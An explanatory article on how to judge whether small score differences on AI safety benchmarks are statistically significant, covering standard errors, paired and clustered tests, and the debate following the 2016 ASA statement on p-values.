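# Statistical significance of small gains on AI safety benchmarks, and what the ASA statement on p-values implies

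## Safety scores and significance tests

A safety benchmark measures how often an AI model behaves safely on a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored by a grading rule. Developers publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Scores often differ between one model and the next by only a point or two out of a hundred, and sometimes by a few tenths of a point. Scientists usually use statistical significance to decide whether a difference is larger than chance alone would readily produce. Tests of significance rely on a number called the p-value. In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA), the professional body of US statisticians, issued a statement on which conclusions p-values can and cannot support.

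AI researchers were late to adopt these methods. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide written at the AI developer Anthropic, Miller (2024) described a field with a "highest number is best" mentality, where authors put the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether its lead could be due to chance. Some developers now report error margins with their scores, but the margins help only readers who know what they cover.

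### From answers to a score

The simplest safety score is the percentage of a model's answers that are graded safe. An evaluator asks the model each question, and a person or another AI model grades the answer as safe or unsafe. The failure rate is 100% minus the safety score, so a model that scores 98% on 1,000 questions has given 20 unsafe answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 contains a typical case. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of answers that did not facilitate the requested harm. Without a system prompt (instructions a product places before the user's message), Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. An answer can fail this test without being flagrantly harmful. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described in detail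 how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively, and many of the answers it flagged had discouraged drug use.

Evaluators also have to decide which answers to count. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese safety benchmark, divides the number of unsafe answers by the total number of safe and unsafe answers. It excludes disputed cases and counts three empty responses as safe refusals. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score under this method, though counting silence as safe is defensible. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) addresses this problem by combining the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to the refusals. The formulas below apply to a single percentage. For a weighted index like this one, an analyst has to calculate the error of each rate and then combine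 the errors.

### Why the score is an estimate

A count of 20 failures in 1,000 questions is exact, but it is only an estimate of how safe the model is. A different 1,000 questions would have produced a different number of failures, and because language models generate text partly at random, the model may answer the same question differently the next time. Anthropic's figures seem to show this variation on a small scale. The company releases its models of this class in two forms that differ only in their safeguards, and it ran these tests without the production safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, apparently one such pair, still scored differently, at 96.94% and 97.09%.

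*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the standard inference in machine learning as using the error rate on a benchmark to estimate the expected error rate on new data. This inference assumes that the benchmark's items are a sample from the same source as the new data.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates, due to chance alone. When every answer is simply safe or unsafe, the formula that Miller gives is

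SE = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. For 98% on 1,000 questions it comes to 0.44 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 97.1% to 98.9%. The multiplier is 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The "95%" describes the method, which would produce intervals containing the true value in 95% of many repeated studies if the assumptions hold.

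### The parts of a significance test

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. In comparisons of two AI models, the null hypothesis is usually that both have the same true failure rate, so any gap between their scores is due to chance.

The analyst divides the observed difference by its standard error to get z, the size of the gap relative to the noise. The p-value, calculated from z, is the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. "Extreme" ordinarily covers gaps in both directions, because either AI model could have scored higher.

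The significance level is the threshold below which researchers call a p-value statistically significant. It is often 0.05, a convention dating to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1925. The significance level is also the false alarm rate researchers accept. When two models are equally safe, a test at the 0.05 level will declare a difference about one time in twenty.

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. For a true difference d and a significance threshold of 0.05, power is approximately the share of the standard normal curve that lies below d/SE − 1.96, where SE is the standard error of the measured difference.

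### 98% against 99% on 1,000 questions

Suppose model A scores 98% and model B scores 99%, each on 1,000 questions. A has failed 20 times and B 10 times. A press release could fairly say that B halved the failure rate. Miller's formulas for two independent samples give, in percentage points:

```
standard error of A's score      √(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000)  =  0.443
standard error of B's score      √(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000)  =  0.315
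standard error of the difference √(0.443² + 0.315²)      =  0.543
z                                1.00 / 0.543            =  1.84
p-value (both directions)                                =  0.07
95% confidence interval          1.00 ± 1.96 × 0.543     =  -0.1 to +2.1
```

The difference is not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The interval ranges from a very slight worsening to a gain as large as A's whole measured failure rate.

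The p-value of 0.07 has a narrow meaning. Take two models with the same true failure rate, give each 1,000 independently drawn questions, grade every answer correctly, and repeat this many times. A gap of one point or more, in either direction, would turn up in about 7% of the repeats. (With only 10 and 20 failures the bell curve is a rough approximation, so the second digit deserves little trust.)

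A p-value of 0.07 does not mean that the models have a 7% chance of being equally safe, or that B is safer with 93% probability. Suppose both sets of answers came from the same model because of a clerical error. The chance of equal safety would then be 100%, but the calculation would still give 0.07, because the numbers 20 and 10 don't reflect how plausible an improvement was to begin with. The ASA's statement warns against this misreading, among others.

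The p-value of 0.07 is also close enough to the 0.05 threshold that one disputed answer in 2,000 could make the difference "significant", though it would hardly change the evidence. If the grader had marked one more of A's answers unsafe, making it 21 failures against 10, the same formula would have given a p-value of about 0.046.

The test also had low statistical power. If the developer had truly halved the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, a comparison of this size would reach p < 0.05 only about 45% of the time.

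For these reasons, some methodologists emphasize confidence intervals over p-values. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for AI evaluation, emphasizes confidence intervals and the size of the difference over tests of a null hypothesis. The package still supports p-values because many journals and researchers expect them. In the example, the interval is more useful than the p-value because it shows how large or small the gain might be. However, both depend on the same assumptions, so an error in those assumptions makes both unreliable.

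Readers can do the same calculation with published scores if they know what the ± means. On Anthropic's test of harmful requests, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.67% (± 0.15%) and Opus 5 scored 96.34% (± 0.16%), a gap of 0.33 percentage points. The p-value is about 0.13 (z = 1.5) if each margin is one standard error, but about 0.003 (z close to 3) if each is the half-width of a 95% interval.

Verbal descriptions of scores are even less precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses "slightly lower" for both the model's rate of harmless responses and its election integrity results. Anthropic attributes the first drop mainly to requests about illegal substances, while the second is within the margin of error.

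### What a claim of improvement is about

This arithmetic depends on what "B is safer than A" means. The claim may cover only these 1,000 questions or all questions of the kind. It may be about this checkpoint (one particular trained copy of a model) or the training method that produced it. These choices can be combined in any way, and broader claims have more sources of error.

| | These questions | All questions of the kind |
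|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint | Chance in the model's answers; grading errors | The same, plus the choice of questions |
| The training method | Chance in the answers; grading errors; chance in training | All of these together |

The choice between columns can change the error margin a great deal. Model A could have scored 98% on the 1,000 questions by always failing the same 20, or by having a 2% chance of failing each question. The formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points in both cases, which is correct for a claim about all questions of this kind. For a claim about these 1,000 questions alone, it is correct only in the second case, because in the first every rerun would return exactly 98% and the standard error would be zero.

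Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They separate benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of items) from generalized accuracy (performance on all potential items similar to those in the set). They analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks. On one of these, a set of science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*. Two analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about significance from the same answers and both be correct, if one was testing benchmark accuracy and the other generalized accuracy.

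Researchers disagree about whether benchmark results should support claims about the fixed set of questions or about a wider population. Miller treats the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen population to measure the underlying skill. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) takes the fixed set as the proper target for comparing two models on the same published problems, and the wider population when the problems represent a range of tasks. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) is more doubtful about the wider target because curated question sets often include adversarial and edge cases and may not represent any population of user queries.

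That doubt matters a lot for safety benchmarks, because they are meant to show how a model will treat requests nobody has written yet. People who write safety questions pick them because they are hard or revealing, so real users' requests may look quite different. The 0.54 points in the worked example cover only the chance variation from drawing 1,000 questions from an imaginary pool that resembles the benchmark. The example also gave each model its own independent sample. Models usually answer the same questions, and comparing their results question by question (a paired comparison) can then reduce the error.

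Anthropic ran its safety tests on the final "snapshot" of Fable 5.1, which is a checkpoint. Even a claim about a checkpoint has to specify how the model was set up. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5. In Anthropic's consumer product, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5.1 scored higher, with 99.53% to Opus 5's 98.54%. Both differences could be real, because the two comparisons test the models in different setups.

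The broadest claims are about training methods. A developer who says that a new technique makes models safer implies that it would do so again in another training run. Each run depends partly on chance, because a random number called the training seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. If A and B are single checkpoints, one from each method, the comparison includes only one training run per method, even if the number of questions rises from 1,000 to 100,000.

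## The ASA statement and the misreadings it answered

Claims of improvement, whether about one checkpoint or a whole training method, often rest on a p-value. People misread p-values in a few predictable ways, and did so long before language model benchmarks existed. The ASA tried to correct those misreadings in its 2016 statement.

### How the statement came about

In February 2014 George Cobb, an emeritus professor at Mount Holyoke College, asked on an ASA discussion forum why so many colleges teach p = 0.05 and why people still use it. He answered that colleges teach it because scientists and journal editors use it, and that people still use it because their colleges taught it. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) describes how this complaint reached the ASA's board when science journalists were already attacking significance tests.

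A year later the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values from their journal. They had already called the procedure invalid in a 2014 editorial (Nuzzo, 2020, *ASA Statement on Statistical Significance & P-Values*). Wasserstein and Lazar called the ban radical. They shared the editors' worry about unreliable findings but considered the misuse of statistics only one cause of them.

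Ronald Wasserstein, the ASA's executive director, recruited more than two dozen experts with a wide range of views. Twenty of them met for two days in October 2015 at the ASA's office in Alexandria, Virginia, with Regina Nuzzo as facilitator. Three months of redrafting followed. The ASA's Executive Committee approved the text on 29 January 2016, and the association announced it in March. It was the ASA's first position on a specific matter of statistical practice. In the ASA's press release, Wasserstein said the statement should steer research into a "post p<0.05 era". He and Lazar also admitted that nothing in it was new, since statisticians had been raising the same concerns for decades.

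### The six principles

The statement's six principles, in paraphrase, each answer a common misreading.

1. A p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified model. People often assume that a small p-value counts only against the null hypothesis. The model also contains assumptions, for example that the observations are independent, and a small p-value may mean that one of those is wrong.

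2. A p-value is neither the probability that a hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data. Anyone who reads p = 0.05 as "a 5% chance that this is a fluke" has made this mistake.

3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion, or a business or policy decision, only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The misreading is that an effect exists at p = 0.049 and vanishes at p = 0.051. The ASA accepts that practical decisions often require a yes or a no. It wants the study's design, the quality of the measurements and outside evidence to count as well.

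4. Proper inference requires full reporting. A p-value does not mean the same thing regardless of how many analyses lay behind it. Someone who runs twenty independent tests on pure noise can expect about one p-value below 0.05, and a reader who sees only that one cannot interpret it. The ASA therefore asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every analysis they ran and all the p-values they computed. One name for the selective alternative is p-hacking.

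5. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect or its importance. Suppose 50.0% of patients recover on one treatment and 50.2% on another. With a million patients in each group the p-value is about 0.005, though hardly anyone would notice the difference. With 20 patients in each group, recovery rates of 50% and 70% give a p-value of about 0.2.

6. By itself, a p-value is not a good measure of evidence. A value near 0.05 offers only weak evidence against the null hypothesis, and a large value is not evidence that the null hypothesis is true.

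Stuart Hurlbert objected to the word "weak" on the day of publication. In a comment under Amstat News' *ASA Releases 'Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values'* (2016), he argued that evidence can only be weak in comparison with something else, and that the ASA had not said what. His point about the text is fair. The missing comparison is how probable the same data would be if the effect were real, and an analyst needs an alternative hypothesis to calculate that.

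Wasserstein and Lazar say that, to keep the statement simple, the group left out alternative hypotheses, power, and the distinction between types of error (false alarms and missed effects), among other things. Some members disagreed with these omissions. Readers therefore learn that a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis, but not how to find that probability or what it depends on.

### How common the misreadings are

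Haller and Krauss (2002), in *Misinterpretations of Significance*, tested whether psychologists at German universities understood the p-value. They described a simple experiment with a significant result (p = 0.01) and asked which of six conclusions followed. None did. Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, give the percentage of each group that accepted each false conclusion:

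| Conclusion drawn from p = 0.01 | Students (44) | Lecturers and professors not teaching statistics (39) | Statistics teachers (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The null hypothesis is certainly false | 34 | 15 | 10 |
| We know the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32 | 26 | 17 |
| The experimental hypothesis is certainly true | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| We know the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true | 59 | 33 | 33 |
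| If we reject the null hypothesis, we know the probability that we are wrong | 68 | 67 | 73 |
| If we repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the results would be significant | 41 | 49 | 37 |
| Accepted at least one of these | 100 | 90 | 80 |

The statistics teachers did worst on the claim that a p-value gives the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake. Rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake only if it is true, so the probability of a mistake is the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which a p-value does not give.

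Every statement in the questionnaire was false, but the researchers had told participants that this was possible. Gigerenzer and colleagues also cite an Israeli study that offered "none of the statements is correct" as an option. Only 13% of the students chose it, even though they had read an article warning against these errors.

Later work has found much the same. *Misconceptions of the p-value among Chilean and Italian Academic Psychologists* (Badenes-Ribera, Frias-Navarro and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 164 academic psychologists and found that the most troublesome error was taking the p-value for the probability that a hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, published between 1963 and 2024, and found misreadings in every group,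 including people with substantial statistical training. Participants made some of these errors less often when they saw confidence intervals instead of p-values, but error rates stayed high. The studies differ too much to give a single overall error rate, and in a few of them the researchers had marked a wrong answer as correct.

### How many significant results are false

An example shows how the second principle matters in practice. Suppose researchers make 1,000 comparisons, 200 of which involve a real difference, using tests with 30% power and a threshold of 0.05. They will detect 30% of the 200 real differences, which is 60, and get false alarms in 5% of the other 800 comparisons, which is 40.

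| | Real difference | No difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not significant | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 significant results, 40 are false. The false alarm rate is still 5%, exactly as the threshold promises, but it is 5% of the comparisons with no real difference. A reader who sees a significant result wants to know something else: what share of the *significant results* are false. In general,

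share false = α × (1 − π) / (α × (1 − π) + power × π)

where α is the significance level and π is the share of comparisons with a real difference.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. With 80% power, the researchers would find 160 of the 200 real differences, and the share of false results would drop to 20%. With 30% power, that share would be 14% if half of the comparisons involved a real difference, and 76% if only one in twenty did. Researchers cannot determine π from a single study's data, so they must judge how plausible the effect was beforehand to convert a p-value into the probability of a mistake.

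Gigerenzer and colleagues make the same point with HIV screening. Among people in no known risk group, about 1 in 10,000 carries the virus. The test detects nearly every infection and gives a false positive for 1 uninfected person in 10,000. A positive test therefore has a p-value of 0.0001 under the null hypothesis of no infection, but the chance that the person is infected is only about 50%. This is because, of every 10,000 people screened, about two test positive, and only about one of them is infected.

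Power of 30% may be unrealistically low, but psychologists have often run weak tests. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that when Jacob Cohen checked experiments in a leading psychology journal in 1962, they had, on average, only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. When two other researchers checked the same journal 24 years later, average power had fallen, and only 2 of 64 researchers had mentioned power.

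The example also supplies the comparison that Hurlbert found missing. The 40% is an average over all significant results, from p = 0.049 down to p = 0.00001. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a result with a p-value very close to 0.05 is about three times as probable when the difference is real as when it is not. Since comparisons without a real difference are four times as common, about 57% of these borderline results are false. Such a result triples the odds that the difference is real, which is useful but much weaker evidence than most people take "significant at the 5% level" to mean.

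The ASA's first principle allows a small p-value to count as evidence against the null hypothesis, even though the calculation assumes that hypothesis is true. Matthews (2026), in an article for the statistics magazine *Significance*, takes the second principle too far in writing that p-values cannot help to decide whether a result is a fluke because they assume that it is one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects in *Comments on "The ASA p-value statement 10 years on"* (2026), which compares a significance test to a proof by contradiction, where a mathematician assumes a claim in order to refute it. Mayo is right that assuming a claim does not prevent us from finding evidence against it. The analogy is inexact in one respect, because an improbable result only makes the assumption less credible and does not refute it outright as a contradiction would. How much less credible depends on how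 well the alternative accounts for the same data.

### Flexible analysis and failed replications in psychology

All of this assumes that the false alarm rate is 5%. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how easily researchers can exceed that rate without faking anything. They simulated experiments in which no effect existed, starting with 20 observations in each group, and analysed each data set in several defensible ways. For each scenario, they ran 15,000 simulations and counted how often at least one analysis reached p < 0.05.

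A researcher who measures two related outcomes, and may report either one or their average, gets a false positive 9.5% of the time. Adding ten more observations per group after a disappointing first test gives 7.7%. The freedom to adjust for gender gives 11.7%, and running three conditions but choosing which to report gives 12.6%. With all four freedoms combined, the false positive rate is 60.7%. (People who evaluate AI models have similar choices, such as which benchmarks to report.)

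Stopping rules matter more than many researchers believed. In another simulation, a researcher started with 10 observations per group, ran a test after each further pair and stopped at the first significant result or at 50 per group. The false positive rate was 22%. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted looking at interim results before deciding when to stop.

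They also ran an experiment to make the point, using genuine data and a legitimate test. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track and then gave their dates of birth. After a statistical adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

With a false positive rate of 60.7%, the researchers in the earlier example would get 486 false positives. Even if they also found all 200 real differences, at least 71% of their significant results would be false. These figures show what flexible analysis *can* do, but not how many psychologists used all four freedoms at once.

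*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports 100 replications done to test findings published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. The 270 contributors used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to review their plans and registered those plans publicly before collecting data. Of the 97 original studies that had reported a positive result, only 35 (36%) produced a significant result in the same direction when repeated. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications.

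The project's other measures gave similar figures. The replication teams judged that 39% of the results had replicated, and 47% of the original effects lay inside the 95% confidence interval of the replication. On the significance test, 50% of the cognitive psychology results replicated, compared with 25% of those in social psychology.

The original p-values were informative about replication, though less so than the 0.05 threshold implied. Of the original findings with p < 0.001, 63% replicated, compared with 26% of those with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04 and 18% of those above 0.04, although the last group had only 11 studies. Under the 0.05 rule, all of these findings had counted equally as significant.

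The 64% of original findings that failed to replicate were not necessarily all false. On average the replications had 92% power, so about 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if the original effects were all real and accurately measured. But the power calculations used the published effect sizes, which tend to be inflated by luck when studies are weak and journals prefer positive results. A real effect of half the published size could easily fail to reach significance in the replication. Differences in samples or settings may also explain some of the failures.

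The Open Science Collaboration considers low power and selective publication plausible causes of the decline. Misread p-values probably contributed to both. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote a 1962 editorial in which A. W. Melton, the editor of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, wrote that the significance level measures confidence that a result is repeatable. An editor who believes this has little reason to ask for a replication or a larger sample, and could reasonably reject a study that misses the threshold.

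### The dispute over "statistically significant"

Matthews, who has covered the controversy for 30 years, complained in 2017 that the ASA had told researchers what to avoid without saying what to use instead. The ASA held a symposium on alternatives that October, and its journal *The American Statistician* published a special issue in March 2019. In the opening editorial, Wasserstein and two co-editors went further than the 2016 statement, writing that researchers should stop using the term "statistically significant" and equivalents such as "p < 0.05" or asterisks in a table. They objected to using cut-offs to sort results into two or more categories, but not to p-values themselves, which they asked researchers to report as plain numbers, such as p = 0.08.

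The same month, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane published a comment in *Nature*, with more than 800 signatories, calling on scientists to retire statistical significance. They too wanted to keep p-values but drop the significance threshold. The journal's editors were more cautious and, Matthews reports, found "reasonable arguments on all sides".

In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. They estimated that findings that met the stricter threshold would be about twice as likely to replicate. Critics replied that 0.005 was just as arbitrary as 0.05, and that researchers would need much larger studies or would miss more real effects.

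The example of 1,000 comparisons supports both arguments. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 cuts the number of false alarms from 40 to 4, and the share of significant results that are false from 40% to about 19%. But the same weak tests would detect only about 17 of the 200 real differences, down from 60. A study designed for 80% power would need roughly 70% more observations to keep that power at the stricter threshold.

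A lower threshold also gives limited protection against flexible analysis. In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher who used all four freedoms still got false positives 21.5% of the time at a threshold of 0.01. Benjamin's group acknowledged that its proposal would not solve p-hacking.

Also in 2018, Daniel Lakens and a large group of co-authors objected to any universal threshold and argued that researchers should choose a significance level for each study and justify it before collecting data. This seems sensible because the harm a false alarm does depends on the setting, although it relies on researchers giving honest reasons.

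Meanwhile, the 2019 editorial was causing trouble for the ASA. Karen Kafadar, its president that year, recalls in *Statistical significance and replicability* (2021) that a legal scholar at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, asked three statisticians what to do now that the ASA had told people not to rely on significance tests in legal cases. The ASA had not said this, and Kafadar set up a task force of prominent statisticians to reply. The members wanted a text short enough for people to read, and one of them counted 45 emails about a single word.

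In *The ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, Benjamini, De Veaux and colleagues (2021) defended p-values and significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, as "important tools that should not be abandoned". They considered thresholds helpful when someone has to act, provided that the threshold reflects the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. Lakens's group had proposed something similar. They also agreed with the 2016 statement that selective reporting can distort the evidence and that statistical significance need not mean practical significance.

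Matthews writes that people who saw misuse as the real problem thought praise for properly used tests missed the point. Mayo answers that defending the tool is to the point when an editorial co-authored by the ASA's executive director calls for abandoning it. Her deeper argument is that researchers who give up every threshold can never say in advance which results would count against a claim, so they have not tested it. They also could not say that a replication had failed.

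Some of this disagreement arises because people use p-values for different purposes. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug needs a rule fixed in advance, because otherwise the company can argue that any result is good enough. Mayo's argument is strong in that case. A scientist summarizing a body of evidence doesn't need such a rule, and labeling results "significant" only discards information that the p-value and confidence interval contain.

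A decade after the ASA's 2016 statement, the dispute over p-values remains unresolved. The statement has had 888,273 views, according to the ASA's *What Does This Number Represent*, and Wasserstein told Matthews that journal editors had become more mindful of good practice. Benjamin now uses 0.005 as his default threshold for claims of new discoveries. David Spiegelhalter, a former president of the Royal Statistical Society, still thinks p-values are too familiar and useful to eliminate, and doubts that the issue is all that important.

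Of these texts, only the 2016 statement is an official ASA position. The 2019 editorial gave the views of its three authors. It first appeared without a disclaimer, and Mayo noted in *Too little, too late* that the journal later added one. Independent groups of researchers wrote the comment in *Nature* and the proposals about thresholds.

The task force's report is easier to mistake for an ASA statement, and Matthews describes it as one. The original plan, quoted in *What's the American Statistical Association gonna say in their Task Force* (2020), was for principles that "the ASA can endorse". But in the published version, Benjamini and colleagues call it the task force's statement and say only that the ASA invited them to publicize it.

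## The number of test questions

Showing a one-point safety gain usually takes more test questions than safety benchmarks contain. The number needed depends on how often the two models being compared fail on the same questions, and on how many of the questions are variations on one another. Published scores don't include this information.

In 2020 Card and colleagues examined GLUE, a then-popular set of language-understanding tests. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), they found many of its test sets too small to confirm the slight improvements researchers were reporting. In a 2024 guide, Miller gathered the standard remedies for this problem from other sciences into one set of formulas, and later work on error margins for language models often starts from that guide.

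### Miller's framework

With the questions treated as random draws from a larger population, Miller splits the score on question i into two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here s_i is the score the model received on question i, 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and x_i is the average score it would get if asked the same question many times. A model that answers a question safely nine times in ten has x_i = 0.9. The last term, ε_i, is the random difference between s_i and x_i, and it averages out to zero.

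The model's true score is the average of x over the whole population of questions. The benchmark average estimates it, with a standard error of

SE = √(Var(s) / n), where Var(s) = Var(x) + average of σ_i²

Var is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), n is the number of questions, and σ_i² is the variance due to chance in the answer to question i. Part of the error comes from which questions the evaluator drew, and the rest comes from chance in the answers. When every answer is either safe or unsafe, Var(s) is the score times one minus the score, which gives the formula used above for 98% on 1,000 questions.

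An evaluator can reduce the variance from randomness in a model's answers by asking each question several times. Var(x), the variance in expected score across questions, is a fixed property of the question population, so only adding questions reduces its contribution to the standard error. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

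### Comparing two models on the same questions

The earlier calculation for 98% against 99% gave each model its own random sample of questions. Developers normally put the same questions to both models, and then a hard question pulls both scores down together, so that its difficulty partly cancels out of the difference. Miller's paired standard error takes this into account:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

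SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the models' scores across questions. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, r is positive and the standard error of the difference shrinks. Miller expects a positive r even for unrelated models and calls the improvement "free" because it requires no extra questions.

When failures are few, an exact test is more reliable than a formula based on the bell curve. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the questions on which the models disagree, since the others can't show which model is safer. If the two models are equally safe, each of these questions is like a coin toss, with A and B equally likely to be the one that failed. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one.

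In the running example, A fails 20 of 1,000 questions and B fails 10. If A also fails all ten of the questions B fails, the models disagree on ten questions, and A fails all of them. Ten fair coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, so the p-value is about 0.002. If the models share no failures, they disagree on 30 questions, which split 20 to 10, and the p-value is about 0.10.

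| Failures shared | Only A fails | Only B fails | Paired standard error (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.041 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.002 |

A system card would print 98% and 99% in every one of these cases. Readers therefore cannot settle from the published scores whether the gain is significant. The calculation for independent samples gave 0.07, which is too pessimistic if the models share many failures. (The 0.10 in the top row is higher than 0.07 because the exact test is more cautious than the bell curve with so few failures. Pairing itself makes almost no difference there.)

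Successive models from one developer probably fail many of the same questions, because their training data and safety training are similar. The developer could replace this guess with data by reporting how many questions only the old model failed and how many only the new one failed. Miller asks for slightly more, namely the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation.

Some researchers already publish the two counts. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) examines whether models that handle both images and text refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools. It tests seven models with and without tools on three safety benchmarks. On one of these, MM-SafetyBench, Qwen3-VL stopped refusing 179 requests when it had tools and started refusing 119 others, a net loss of 60 refusals (p = 0.0006). Claude Opus 4.7 had a smaller net loss, 53, but the evidence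 for it was stronger (p = 0.00004). It stopped refusing 107 requests and started refusing 54, and with fewer changes in total, chance alone would be less likely to produce a net loss that large.

### Prompts that share a source

All of this assumes that the questions are independent draws, but in safety benchmarks they often aren't. Benchmark builders create many prompts from a limited number of harmful requests by rewording them, translating them or placing them in jailbreak templates (standard texts designed to stop a model from refusing). A model that refuses a request in one wording will probably refuse it in another, so the second prompt adds less information than the first.

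Statisticians call such a family of related questions a cluster. Miller's clustered standard error is equivalent to

SE_clustered = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

where s_ic is the score on question i of cluster c and s̄ is the overall average. The inner sum adds up how far the scores in one cluster lie from the average. The formula then squares each cluster's total and adds the squares. If the failures are scattered, the totals stay small. If they come in families, a few totals are large, and squaring makes them larger still.

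Suppose the 1,000 questions in the running example are really 100 harmful requests, each in ten wordings. A's 20 failures could fall on 20 different requests or on just two, with every wording of each failing:

```
20 failures on 20 requests   √(20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2²) / 1,000  =  0.4 points
20 failures on 2 requests    √(2 × 9.8² + 98 × 0.2²) / 1,000   =  1.4 points
```

The ordinary formula gives 0.44 points in both cases. In the second case that is less than a third of the right figure.

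Clustering can also invalidate the strongest result in the paired table. If A fails all ten wordings of two requests and B fails all ten wordings of one of them, B's failures are all shared and the exact test gives p = 0.002. But the models disagree on only one request, and a single disagreement is no evidence of a difference between them.

Miller measured the effect on data from Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The number of questions needed grows with the square of this ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably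 too narrow.

Survey statisticians have a quick approximation for the same correction. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety benchmarks:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. Even a weak correlation matters. With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 3.4, and 1,000 prompts are worth about 290.

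In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) expanded 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, into 216,486 multilingual prompts. They removed the harmful words from each request, translated the rest into other languages, and filled the gaps with new harmful content. This produced up to 15 versions per request in each of 60 languages. They also added harmless look-alikes and versions with local references.

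They computed their confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the existing data and records how much the result varies, rather than treating these as 216,486 independent observations. Each of the 2,000 samples drew from the 200 original requests and included all the descendants of each request drawn. Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated harmful prompts, with a 95% interval of 12.2% to 15.2%. If the roughly 170,000 translated harmful prompts had been independent, the margin would have been about ±0.16 points instead of ±1.5. The actual interval is nine times as wide, about what 2,000 independent prompts would give. This is still much more precise than the results on the 200 English originals, where Gemma-4-31B's failure rate of 6.5% has an interval of 3.5% to 10.0%.

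Other recent safety work follows the same rule. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their paraphrases, and *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) resamples whole harmful behaviours.

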